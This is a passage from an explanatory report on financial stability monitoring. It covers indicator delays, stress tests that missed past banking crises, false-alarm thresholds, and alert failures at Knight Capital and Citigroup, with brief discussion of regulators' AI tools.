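| ESRB dashboard | Quarterly | About 3 weeks after production, and longer for many of the data | A mixture |
| OFR Financial Stress Index | Each US trading day | Two business days | Coincides |
| CISS, newer version | Daily | Short, because it uses market prices | Coincides |
| SRISK | Changes with share prices, but debt figures are usually quarterly | Short for prices, weeks or months for debt | Meant to lead |
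| BIS credit-to-GDP gap | Quarterly | Usually more than 5 months | Meant to lead |

YCharts' *OFR Financial Stress Index*, a page on an independent financial data site, showed the value for 22 April 2026 on 24 April, which matches the OFR's two-day delay.

### The age of a quarterly figure

A quarterly figure gets older after publication, because people go on using it until the next one arrives. Its age is

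age = publication delay + days since publication

A quarterly figure published with a 75-day delay is 75 days old when it appears and 75 + 91 = 166 days old just before the next figure replaces it 91 days later. Its average age in use is 75 + 91 ÷ 2 ≈ 120 days.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common rules for EU banks, publishes data on them every quarter. According to its *Risk dashboard*, the figures for the second quarter of 2026 were due on 17 September, 79 days after the quarter ended. Users would therefore be working with figures that are 79 days old at release and up to 170 days old before the next quarter's replace them.

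Recognising a trend takes longer. Suppose risk starts to build on 1 January and an official wants to see two quarterly rises before acting. With a 75-day delay, the second rise, in the end-of-June data, appears on 13 September, more than eight months after the build-up began. Detecting critical slowing down is not feasible with quarterly data, because collecting 400 readings would take a century.

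A 120-day delay matters more when the danger grows quickly. It is about a ninth of the time available if household debt builds up over three years, but two-thirds if hedge funds build up a dangerous position in six months. Even the OFR's two-day delay is far too long for monitoring the trading programs in the flash crash, and an index calculated once a day might barely register a fall that reverses the same afternoon.

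### Why faster data can be worse

Market prices are available almost immediately, but they reflect what traders think, and traders may be calm because they have not noticed the danger. For example, high share prices lower the OFR's stress index. Monin points out that historically high prices can also be a vulnerability, because they leave more room for a fall and suggest that investors have become complacent.

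SRISK has the same problem. If the price of the example bank's shares doubles while its debt and the expected loss stay the same, the estimated shortfall drops from £3.92 billion to

0.08 × 95 − 0.92 × 0.4 × 20 = £0.24 billion

The bank owes as much as before, and its loans may be no safer. If the share price was right, the bank is better able to survive a crash, but if it was a bubble, the indicator has improved while the danger grew.

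OFR's *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026) estimates that hedge funds' positions in US government debt and related contracts grew by $1 trillion in 2025, to $4.1 trillion, while volatility was "noticeably tame". Rapid sales of these positions could strain that market and others. In April 2026 the OFR's stress index was about −2.1, well below normal. By July the Bank of England judged that several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time, and it reported a substantial rise in borrowing by investors in shares. The two assessments are compatible because the index measures present disruption, while the Bank was assessing what could go wrong.

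Balance-sheet data can reveal such positions if someone collects them. The OFR recently began collecting data on a large part of the *repo* market, in which firms make short-term loans secured on bonds or other assets. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, this made over $5 trillion of lending visible to regulators, on top of the $7 trillion they could already see. Updating the old data more often would not have revealed this additional lending.

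Collecting data like these takes staff, and the OFR's workforce fell from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 by the end of September, as Kutler (2026) reports in *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*. The budget document puts the 2026 workforce at 72 full-time posts and cuts the centre that handles data from 29 posts to 10. The OFR has also closed a platform on which US regulators could analyse data together, about two years after launching it.

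The OFR still has its daily stress index and separate monitors of hedge funds and large banks. It once also had a broader Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor, which Monin described as intended to give advance warning. As of September 2026, the list of monitoring tools in the OFR's *Promoting financial stability* did not include that monitor.

Indices can also become outdated when the markets they measure change. *The Transition to Alternative Reference Rates in the OFR Financial Stress Index* (Bejarano, 2023) reports that seven of the index's 33 variables relied on obsolete interest rates by June 2023. The OFR had designed the index so that such variables could be replaced. The ECB's *Composite indicator of systemic stress (CISS)* lists the newer index as daily, the original as weekly and a version for government bonds as monthly. In spring 2026 the ECB was still updating the daily index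 but had not updated its euro-area government-bond series since May 2025.

### Every order, a few days later

US regulators have records detailed enough to show trading programs reacting to one another. After the flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The trail records each order in US-listed shares and options from the broker who receives it to the final trade, including changes and cancellations.

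The SEC's 2012 rule gives brokers until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, and regulators get the data, with errors corrected, on the fifth trading day. If another flash crash happened on a Thursday afternoon, investigators would have the first records on Friday and a corrected set the following Thursday. That is much faster than in 2010, when they needed months, but still too slow to help anyone stop the crash.

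Even with faster delivery, investigators may struggle to establish which of two brokers' programs acted first. The system's rules allow brokers' clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. Haldane put the fastest trades at 10 microseconds, so 5,000 could take place one after another in that interval.

The audit trail is more useful for preventing the next failure. If investigators can work out how a group of programs caused a crash, they can look for the same pattern in later data and perhaps design an indicator for it.

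### What authorities track about AI

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report suggested indicators for how widely firms use AI and for several dangers, including reliance on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber attacks and poorly understood models. Most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring.

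The Bank of England's newer framework focuses on AI as an investment. The Bank watches the share prices of AI companies, how much they borrow and how much investors have borrowed to buy their shares.

| What authorities could measure | What it would show about interaction |
|---|---|
| How many firms use AI | How widespread the conditions for it are |
| How many firms share a supplier | One reason their systems might act alike |
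| AI companies' share prices and debts | Nothing directly |
| Correlation between trades | A possible symptom, which shared news can also cause |
| Orders labelled by the algorithm that placed them | Which programs tend to act after which others |

India's market regulator, SEBI, already has something like the last of these. In *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*, Chakraborty and Bhatia describe analysts using AI to search for anomalies in trading volumes, derivative positions and algorithmic identifiers. In one case, SEBI took action against a JPMorgan Chase unit six days after its systems flagged suspicious trading, according to a person familiar with the matter. It later lifted a trading ban, and its investigation continues. Six days is quick for a suspected manipulation case, but most of the response time evidently came after detection.

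Other regulators are building similar tools. The FCA plans a "market first responder agent" to supervise about 9,000 smaller firms that report transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026). It will draw on data sets that grow by a billion rows a day. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that the head of the US futures regulator has said his agency is building AI to police markets. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

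Most of these tools are built to detect misconduct, so in an interaction failure they could check every participant and flag nothing wrong. The same data might still be useful if regulators searched for programs whose trades trigger one another.

Supervisors also need to know how their AI tools behave in a crisis. At a May 2026 conference panel, recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described giving language models seven thinly disguised financial crises from the past century. The models tended to overstate trivial problems and understate serious ones. A monitoring tool that did the same would raise false alarms in calm periods and fail to warn of serious trouble. Kedrosky called his work experimental and gave few details, so his findings are a reason to test such tools but not enough to judge them.

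He also described a simulated market in which AI traders watched all the other activity and adapted to it. Once they made up about 6% of the market, or even less, trading became synchronised and one crisis followed another. The threshold in real markets, if there is one, could be very different. A regulator watching for it would need to know what share of orders such traders place, but the British survey counts the firms that use AI.

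## Financial crises that stress tests missed

A dashboard with old or incomplete data might still be more useful than a stress test that finds nothing wrong. Advocates of monitoring can point to banks, most clearly Iceland's, that passed an official test while investors were already worried about them, then failed within months.

### Iceland's solid banks

FME, Iceland's financial supervisor, announced that the country's four largest commercial banks had passed its regular stress test, which used their accounts for the end of June 2008. FME's director called their capital ratios "solid". In early October three of the four, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, collapsed. The three made up nearly nine-tenths of the banking system, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Stability*.

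To pass, a bank had to keep its capital ratio above 8% after several simultaneous shocks. The three banks passed comfortably. Figures in IPE, a pensions publication, show Glitnir's ratio falling from 11.2% to 10.8%, Kaupthing's from 11.2% to 10.6% and Landsbanki's from 10.3% to 9.4%. The criteria from FME (2008) explain why the falls were so small:

- Icelandic shares that the bank owned lost 35% of their value, and foreign shares 25%.
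- Its bonds lost 7%, except those with less than a year to run.
- The króna, Iceland's currency, weakened by 20%.
- Loans that were already in trouble, and assets the bank had taken over, lost 20%.

The loan losses in this scenario were tiny. Kaupthing reported that borrowers had stopped paying on 1.03% of its loans at the end of 2007, so a 20% loss on those would have cost it

0.20 × 1.03% ≈ 0.2%

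of its lending. The criteria didn't list any losses on healthy loans, many of which were less safe than they looked. Flannery (2009), in *Iceland’s Failed Banks*, a post-mortem for the official investigation, found that shares were the main security for 14% of lending by the parent companies of Glitnir and Landsbanki in mid-2007, and for 23% at Kaupthing's. A fall in share prices would therefore hurt the banks through their customers as well as through the shares they owned.

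The criteria also left out loss of funding. The three banks obtained 75% of their money from wholesale markets, where large investors can refuse to lend again. A test that subtracts losses from reported capital is also unreliable if the reported figure is wrong, and Flannery thought it quite possible that bad loans had already made the banks insolvent.

Investors were much more worried. A *credit default swap* is a form of insurance against a borrower's default, and its *spread* is the yearly price. *Can the Icelandic meltdown be avoided?*, a trade-press article from spring 2008, put Glitnir's spread at 1,436 basis points, or 14.36% of the insured amount, on 31 March. If investors expect to recover a fraction *R* of their money after a default, the yearly chance of default is roughly

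*p* = spread ÷ (1 − *R*)

Assuming creditors would recover 40% of their money, Glitnir's spread implied a chance of default of about 24% a year. This probably overstates the risk investors saw, because sellers of default insurance charge more than the losses they expect. IceNews, using Glitnir's own figures, reported a lower peak of about 1,000 basis points, which is still high for a solid bank.

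Icelandic officials saw the spreads peak six months before the collapse, but many thought the spreads were wrong. The prime minister and several banks blamed market manipulation, according to IceNews. FME's director had largely agreed with analysts who said the spreads gave an inaccurate picture of the banks. The central bank did respond, raising its interest rate to 15.5% on 10 April and preparing to borrow more foreign currency. By 25 April Glitnir's spread had halved to 694 basis points, so someone who trusted the indicator completely would have been less worried than in late March.

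It is unclear what a more alarmed official could have done in six months. A Merrill Lynch analyst quoted in the article estimated the banks' foreign debt at €45 billion, in an economy of about €13 billion. Iceland had foreign currency reserves of $2.55 billion.

Flannery describes how the rating agency Fitch wrote in February 2006, two and a half years before the collapse, that Iceland's credit boom gave "most cause for concern". Fitch also cautioned that the banks would be in trouble if they were shut out of international markets for any length of time, which is itself a simple stress scenario. The warning might have left enough time to shrink the banks. They took some corrective measures after a brief funding crisis that spring, but their assets more than doubled over 2006 and 2007.

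### Why the official tests were so reassuring

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, knew of no system-wide stress test that had identified the build-up of danger before the 2008 crisis. They open with an assessment of Iceland, dated 19 August 2008, in which the IMF said that stress tests suggested the system was resilient. But the IMF also cautioned, in the summary of *Iceland* (2008), that the banks' capital might not be an adequate buffer. The public couldn't read either statement in time, because the IMF did not publish the report until 8 December (Central Bank of Iceland, *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland*, 2008).

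Borio and colleagues think the models were badly suited to stress testing. In a fragile system, an ordinary shock can cause a collapse because one firm's reaction harms the next. Most of the models left out these reactions or included only weak versions of them, so analysts had to assume enormous shocks to produce any damage. Such shocks sound implausible in good times. For example, one closely watched gap between two short-term interest rates had usually been 10 to 15 basis points, but it passed 300 during the crisis. It would have been hard to convince people beforehand that a scenario with that number was plausible.

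Even a severe scenario could be too mild, as one test of a portfolio of securities backed by pools of loans showed. The test used a common pre-crisis method, which treated each security like a company bond with the same credit rating. It assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, and that the prices of securities that did not default would fall by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Actual losses were worse in every rating category except the safest. The Swiss bank UBS had a more basic problem. Its models treated much of its exposure to such securities as fully hedged and counted it as zero, so even a scenario matching the actual crisis would have shown no losses on that exposure.

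Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, checked whether history would have suggested severe enough scenarios. For each of 43 banking crises, they fitted a simple model of economic growth to the data available beforehand and shocked it with the worst surprise in that country's record. The simulated fall in growth was milder than the real one in 67% of cases. These included all 11 crises that began in 2007 or 2008, such as Iceland's and Ireland's. The simulation was too mild in 36% of crises that began when the economy was already weak, compared with 83% of those that followed strong growth.

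Ireland's official tests were as reassuring as Iceland's. In late 2007 the Irish central bank judged that the country's banks were well placed to withstand adverse developments, but less than a year later the government had to guarantee most of their debts. The banks' shares had been falling since the first half of 2007, which gave over a year of warning, but bank shares were also falling in many other countries, including some whose banks survived.

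Borio and colleagues distrust stress tests only as a source of warning in quiet times. Once a crisis has begun, everyone knows roughly where the danger is and takes bad news seriously, so a test can show how much capital the banks need.

### Calm markets before the storm

Market indicators did nearly as badly as stress tests in these crises. Before the summer of 2007, US share prices were high and expected volatility was low. The market price of insurance against a joint failure of large banks was also unusually low, and rose only once markets were openly in trouble. Borio and colleagues call this the *paradox of financial instability*: the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable, because the same optimism that raises prices also encourages people to borrow.

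The Icelandic spreads gave six months' warning of Iceland's collapse but no comparable warning of the global crisis, which was already more than half a year old when the spreads peaked. By then, investors had seen other banks lose their funding and were looking for the next one.

Borio and colleagues put more trust in slower signals, such as a wide credit-to-GDP gap combined with property prices well above trend. They cite research in which such signals gave fairly reliable warning a few years ahead. The signals are too general to show which banks would fail or how, so Borio and colleagues suggest using them to decide when to make stress tests harsher, rather than to replace the tests.

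### Dexia, 2011

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments, passed the European stress test in July 2011. Its core capital ratio in the adverse scenario was 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. By October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments were breaking the bank up and guaranteeing its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing. Like Iceland's supervisor, the European authorities had tested capital but not funding.

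SRISK, the estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a market crash, gives a very different impression. In mid-2011 Dexia had roughly €500 billion of debt and shares worth about €4 billion. If the shares lost 60% in a crash and the bank needed capital of 8%, the shortfall would be

0.08 × 500 − 0.92 × 0.4 × 4 ≈ €38.5 billion

or almost ten times what the whole bank was worth to its shareholders.

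But with these assumptions, the formula produces a shortfall for any bank whose shares are worth less than about 22% of its debt, which would have included most large European banks at the time. A supervisor who acted on every shortfall would have intervened at Dexia, but also at many banks that survived.

Default swap spreads can mislead in the other direction, narrowing while a bank remains weak. Dexia's spread fell from 550 to 380 basis points within days of its 2008 rescue, as *CDS spreads on Icelandic banks hit new highs* reported. The spread measures the risk to lenders, which falls when governments are willing to pay.

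### Pension funds and gilts, 2022

The crisis in UK government bonds (gilts) is the best example here of an interaction failure. Liability-driven investment funds were forced to keep selling bonds until the Bank of England began buying them on 28 September 2022.

In 2018 the Bank of England considered a sudden rise of one percentage point in interest rates and found that pension funds and similar investors could probably meet the resulting demands for cash. In September 2022 long-term gilt yields rose by more than that within days, partly because the funds themselves were selling gilts.

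Yields had already been rising for most of the year, and anyone could follow them live, but they were easy to misread. Rising yields reduce the present value of future pensions, so the ratio of assets to liabilities was improving for many schemes. The danger depended on how much the funds had borrowed and how fast they could raise cash, and regulators had no live measure of either for the whole market.

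### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The bank had not yet entered the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. It would probably have looked fine if it had, because the 2022 scenario was a deep recession with low interest rates, which would have supported the value of its bonds. But from mid-2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own stress tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals. Management changed some of the assumptions it used to measure its risks but did not fully address the risks.

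The bank's shares were worth more on 8 March than at the start of the year, and then fell by 60% in a day. Its quarterly accounts were a better indicator than its share price the day before the run, even though they were months old. They showed that at the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, compared with about $16 billion of equity.

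### A forecast three months ahead

Perhaps the best recent attempt to predict such episodes from live data is by researchers at the BIS and their colleagues. Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, chose a target that works as a general measure of strain. Suppose a euro buys 1.10 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, so a trader who goes through dollars gets 165.00 yen for a euro. If the direct price is 165.02 yen, there is a gap:

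gap = direct price − (dollars per euro × yen per dollar) = 0.02 yen

Traders can profit from such a gap and normally close it within seconds. If gaps become large or erratic, something is stopping traders from closing them. The researchers measured the gap every minute, took its standard deviation for each day and averaged the results over 20 days.

They then trained a neural network with a memory of past data on 125 daily series, including exchange rates, bond yields and share volatility. Each day the network forecast the 20-day average that would begin 60 business days (about three months) later. It also gave each series a weight, so a supervisor could see which mattered most to the forecast. Training stopped at the end of 2020, and the test covered the next three and a half years.

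The network's forecasts were less accurate than those of a simple statistical model that mostly assumed conditions in three months would be the same as today. This was true both for 43 observations spread across the test period and for ten dates of known market stress. The average difference in error was 39% of the standard deviation of the quantity being forecast. Aquilina and colleagues call this difference small, but that seems to understate it.

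The researchers put more weight on how closely the network's forecasts followed what happened. The forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes and remained informative when the simple model's forecasts were included. They therefore contained some information about when strain would rise and fall, though they were biased about its level. A supervisor would have to correct that bias, and the researchers estimated the correction from the test period itself, which nobody could have done in 2021.

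The hits are harder to assess. Aquilina and colleagues see signs of rising strain in their graph before the gilt crisis and especially before the banking trouble of March 2023, but they didn't set an alarm level, so false alarms can't be counted. In a later summary, they argue that the network's steadier forecasts should mean fewer false alarms. Steadiness doesn't show that a forecast is useful, though, because one that never changed would be steadier still. The ten stress dates also fall in seven of the 42 months they tested, so a warning for a month picked at random would have had a one in six chance of being right.

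The network's clearest failure was at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which it essentially did not forecast even though those months were in its training data. The researchers point out that the cause was completely outside the financial system. That is a reasonable explanation, but live monitoring is supposed to help most with causes that nobody has thought of.

The gilt crisis shows how little anyone could have learned from such a forecast. A warning 60 business days before 28 September would have come in early July, two months before the government whose budget set off the crisis took office. It would have predicted larger gaps between euro and yen prices, which would have been hard to connect to British pension funds.

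Aquilina and colleagues tried to fill that gap with an LLM. They gave it about 1,000 news articles from the first half of July 2023, told it which series had high weights, and asked for three developments that a supervisor should watch. The first it listed was disagreement about US interest rate policy, which they connect to the sharp fall in US government bonds that October. They say they chose this model because its training data ended in early 2023. The result would mean little if the model had seen later text. Even if it had not, this is only one success, and the answer was fairly safe because investors often disagree about US interest rates.

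Other attempts have had mixed results. In slides on the subject, Gelos, one of the co-authors, cites a 2019 study in which machine learning predicted banking crises poorly, and two from 2020 that had better results using broader definitions of a crisis. The ECB has since used millions of news reports to try to estimate the likelihood and severity of possible trigger events, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026). The ECB was at least looking for the kind of outside shock that the currency forecast missed.

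### Which did better

| Crisis | Stress tests | Live or market signals | Warning time | Response to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global crisis, 2007 | Reassuring | Calm | Almost none | None |
| Ireland, 2008 | Reassuring | Falling bank shares | Over a year, but not specific to Ireland | Too little to prevent the guarantee |
| Iceland, 2008 | All four banks passed | Very high default-swap spreads | Six months, then the signal halved | Higher interest rates, plans to borrow reserves |
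| Dexia, 2011 | Passed easily | Shares tiny relative to debt | Months, but true of many banks | Not enough to secure its funding |
| Gilts, 2022 | One-point rise looked manageable | Rising yields; currency forecast | Up to three months, judged afterwards | None based on the forecast, which came later |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Outside the official test; failed its own | Shares up on the year; currency forecast | About eight months from its own tests | Management changed assumptions |

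Live indicators did better than the official stress tests in Iceland and arguably at Dexia. They did no better before 2007, and at Silicon Valley Bank a stress test gave the earlier warning. This record supports using market signals to question reassuring stress test results, but it doesn't show that monitoring can replace scenarios. It also makes both methods look better than they are, because it covers only crises and leaves out false alarms.

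In several of these cases, the important question was what would happen if lenders or depositors wanted their money back. Fitch examined this risk for Iceland in 2006, and Silicon Valley Bank examined it for itself. The official tests of Iceland's banks and Dexia left it out, though a supervisor could have added it without faster data.

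## False alarms, thresholds and warnings nobody acted on

Quiet periods far outnumber crises, so even an indicator with a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

Suppose a crisis follows 2% of quarters. An indicator signals before 90% of crises, and it also signals in 10% of quiet quarters. Over 1,000 quarters the results would be:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
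|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |

The share of alarms that are real is

18 ÷ 116 ≈ 16%

The indicator is still informative. An alarm raises the chance of a crisis from 2% to 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. But an official would get an alarm roughly every two years and a real one roughly every 14, and could easily see no more than two or three real ones in a career. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% without the indicator missing any more crises.

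### Thousands of alarms at once

A much lower false alarm rate does not solve the problem at machine speed, because a monitor takes so many readings. The US stock market is open for 23,400 seconds a day. If an alarm on one share goes off falsely once in a million seconds of trading, the average wait between false alarms is

1,000,000 ÷ 23,400 ≈ 43 trading days

That seems excellent. But a regulator who watches 8,000 securities this way gets

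8,000 × 23,400 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 187 false alarms a day

or one about every two minutes. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is 31 hours of work, enough to keep five people busy for the whole trading day. To get down to one false alarm a day, the alarm on each security could go off falsely only once in 8,000 trading days, or about 32 years.

The alarms would come in bursts, because the same news moves many shares. An interest rate announcement might set off thousands in a few seconds, which would look a lot like the interaction failure the regulator was watching for. Waiting until several alarms go off together would filter out unrelated errors but not these bursts.

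### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more crises and causes more false alarms. One way to choose is to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, did this for booms in share and property prices in 18 rich countries. They wanted an indicator that would signal up to six quarters before the start of a boom that would end in a serious loss of economic output. They measured a policymaker's loss as

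*L* = θ × (share of costly booms missed) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate)

Both shares are counted in quarters. The weight θ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for policymakers who mind missed booms more. A policymaker who ignores the indicator and never acts misses everything, for a loss of θ. One who always acts has a false alarm rate of 100%, for a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator is therefore useful only if it beats the better of these two:

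usefulness = (the smaller of θ and 1 − θ) − *L*

The indicator in the table misses 10% of events and has a false alarm rate of 10%, so *L* is 0.1 whatever θ is. Its usefulness is 0.4 if θ is 0.5, but −0.05 if θ is 0.05, in which case the policymaker should ignore it. Economists had usually applied an easier test, in which the false alarm rate divided by the share of events caught must be below 1. This indicator scores 0.11, so it passes easily even when θ is 0.05.

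Alessi and Detken thought that central bankers probably had a θ below 0.5, meaning that they were more averse to false alarms than to missed crises, although the 2008 crisis might have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still cut interest rates and lend freely after the crash. If it acts on a false alarm, the public will blame it for ending the boom. Even if the alarm is real and the bank prevents a crash, critics may say that policy was too tight, because nobody can see what would otherwise have happened. This gives officials a reason to wait even when acting would be better for everyone else.

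In 2013 Sarlin proposed a loss function that also takes account of how rare crises are. When crises follow only 2% of quarters, a θ of 0.5 treats one missed quarter as being as bad as 49 false alarms, which the policymaker may not have intended. Counting individual mistakes makes the trade-off clearer. The indicator in the table catches 18 and gives 98 false alarms, so it is better than never acting only if a miss is more than

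98 ÷ 18 ≈ 5.4

times as bad as a false alarm.

Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that this method's results change too much with small changes in the policymaker's stated preferences. For example, raising the weight on misses from 0.95 to 0.99 makes each miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19 times, and few officials could say which ratio they meant.

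Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, also showed that if the threshold is whichever one would have worked best in the past, it shifts as new data arrive, so an alarm can start or stop when the danger hasn't changed. They propose setting the threshold from preferences alone. Under this rule, somebody who thinks a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm would act whenever the estimated probability is above 20%. On average the rule did better on new data, both in simulations and in two existing models of financial crises that they rebuilt. But it needs a reliable probability, which nobody has for a type of failure that has never happened.

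### What the response costs

The cost of a false alarm is mostly the cost of what people do about it. If a response works, it is worth making when

probability of a real crisis > cost of the response ÷ harm it prevents

Say a crash would do £1 billion of harm. If a brief trading pause costs £1 million and would prevent the crash, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a crash is above 0.1%, so up to 999 false alarms for every real one would be tolerable. If the response is a bank rescue that costs £500 million, the probability has to be above 50%, and more than one false alarm for every real one is too many. The indicator whose alarms are real 16% of the time is accurate enough to justify the pause, but not nearly accurate enough to justify the rescue.

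An authority can therefore give the same indicator several thresholds, making a phone call when the lowest is crossed and taking expensive measures when the highest is crossed. The calculation is harder with real policies, and *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) lists the difficulty of assessing a policy's costs and benefits among the practical problems in judging an indicator.

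The 187 daily false alarms are less of a problem if each one automatically pauses trading for five minutes in the affected share only. No one has to read them, and each share loses five minutes of trading every 43 days. If each alarm paused the whole market, the pauses would add up to more than 15 hours a day, over twice as long as the market is open.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. Knight's computers had been sending emails about the problem for an hour and a half before the market opened, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

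Knight had updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician copied the new version to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg, so once the function started it would keep trading.

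The emails began at about 8:01 a.m. They named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven reached a group of staff before trading began at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The more harmless automated emails those staff were used to getting, the harder these would have been to spot.

When the market opened, 212 small customer orders set off 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a huge position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace of trading, Knight would have passed that limit in under a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The risk screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

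Detection was quick, but the rest of the response took 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for this kind of incident. Its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading, and at one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned Power Peg on there too.

This was one firm's fault rather than an interaction failure, though it affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC concluded that a check by a second technician or a procedure for including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. It also said staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

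### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup the warnings reached the right person, but there were too many of them. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so the order came to $444 billion.

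The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the program used a price of −1 instead of the real one. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. That warning showed no figure, only a message that the value could not be found. But 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. A last box showed the value of the remainder, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

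Two teams were supposed to notice this kind of error. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each large order, but did not pass them on. When share prices fell, the same desk called colleagues and searched the news to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody answered.

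By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares had fallen by about 4% within five minutes. The losses could have been far worse, but automatic controls had stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the order, and the trading program was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice.

The automatic controls also had weaknesses. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on total order size since 2013 that would have stopped this entire order, but the London desk did not have it. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved beyond a set limit. Staff had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020 and never reviewed it. People who monitor AI agents will also have to decide whether to keep their definition of "normal" fixed or adjust it as conditions change.

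In November 2020 a trader had closed the pop-up warning for an order that had a real problem, and explained that traders saw the warning frequently. Auditors had reported that same year that managers didn't monitor whether traders were right to override warnings.

### Fewer alarms, better ranked

Ranking the alerts would have helped the trader, who needed one line showing that the order was for $444 billion. After a smaller incident elsewhere in 2018, Citigroup had already found that staff dealt with alerts one after another because their screen did not rank them by size or urgency.

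Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried ranking on an AI system that checks company accounts for unrecorded debts. They adapted four levels of severity from a US military safety standard:

- Level 1 failures undermine the whole process, so the work stops and a person takes over.
- Level 2 failures produce seriously wrong results, and a person must review them before anyone relies on them.
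- Level 3 failures leave the results usable, and people check a sample from time to time.
- Level 4 failures hardly matter, and software handles them.

In 220 runs on invented documents, monitors produced 10,210 findings at level 3 and 243 at level 2. Fixed rules sent only the level 2 findings to people, who had about one finding per run to review instead of about 48.

This shows that ranking can save a lot of work, but not that it keeps the right alarms. The researchers planted errors in some documents, but faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the errors, so the monitors could not tell these documents from clean ones. They used no data from real deployments, and most of them work for a company in this field. The second team's software at Citigroup also cut its alerts, from 234 to eight, and made the problem look small.

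Interaction failures are especially hard to rank. If 1,000 agents each behave slightly oddly in the same way, a system that ranks them one by one will record 1,000 minor findings and alert nobody. Grouping related findings first and then ranking the groups by their combined size would be better, but somebody has to decide what counts as related.

Having fewer alarms also makes it harder to notice when one has stopped working. In January 2021 Citigroup's trading business asked its technology staff to turn off a redundant check. Because of a software bug, this also turned off a control against duplicate orders, along with its notifications. That May the firm generated over a million orders in one share, at about 600 a second, and an outside exchange was the first to notice. Before the North American blackout of 2003, alarms in an Ohio control room also failed without the operators knowing.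 Regularly sending a harmless test signal is an easy way to detect such failures.

### Permission to stop

Senior staff at Knight could see the position growing, so better alarms would not have been enough. A rehearsal might have taught them to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Rehearsals also show how long a response takes, which people otherwise have to guess. Practising for one failure is less useful if the next one is different, but disconnecting works against many faults before anyone knows the cause.

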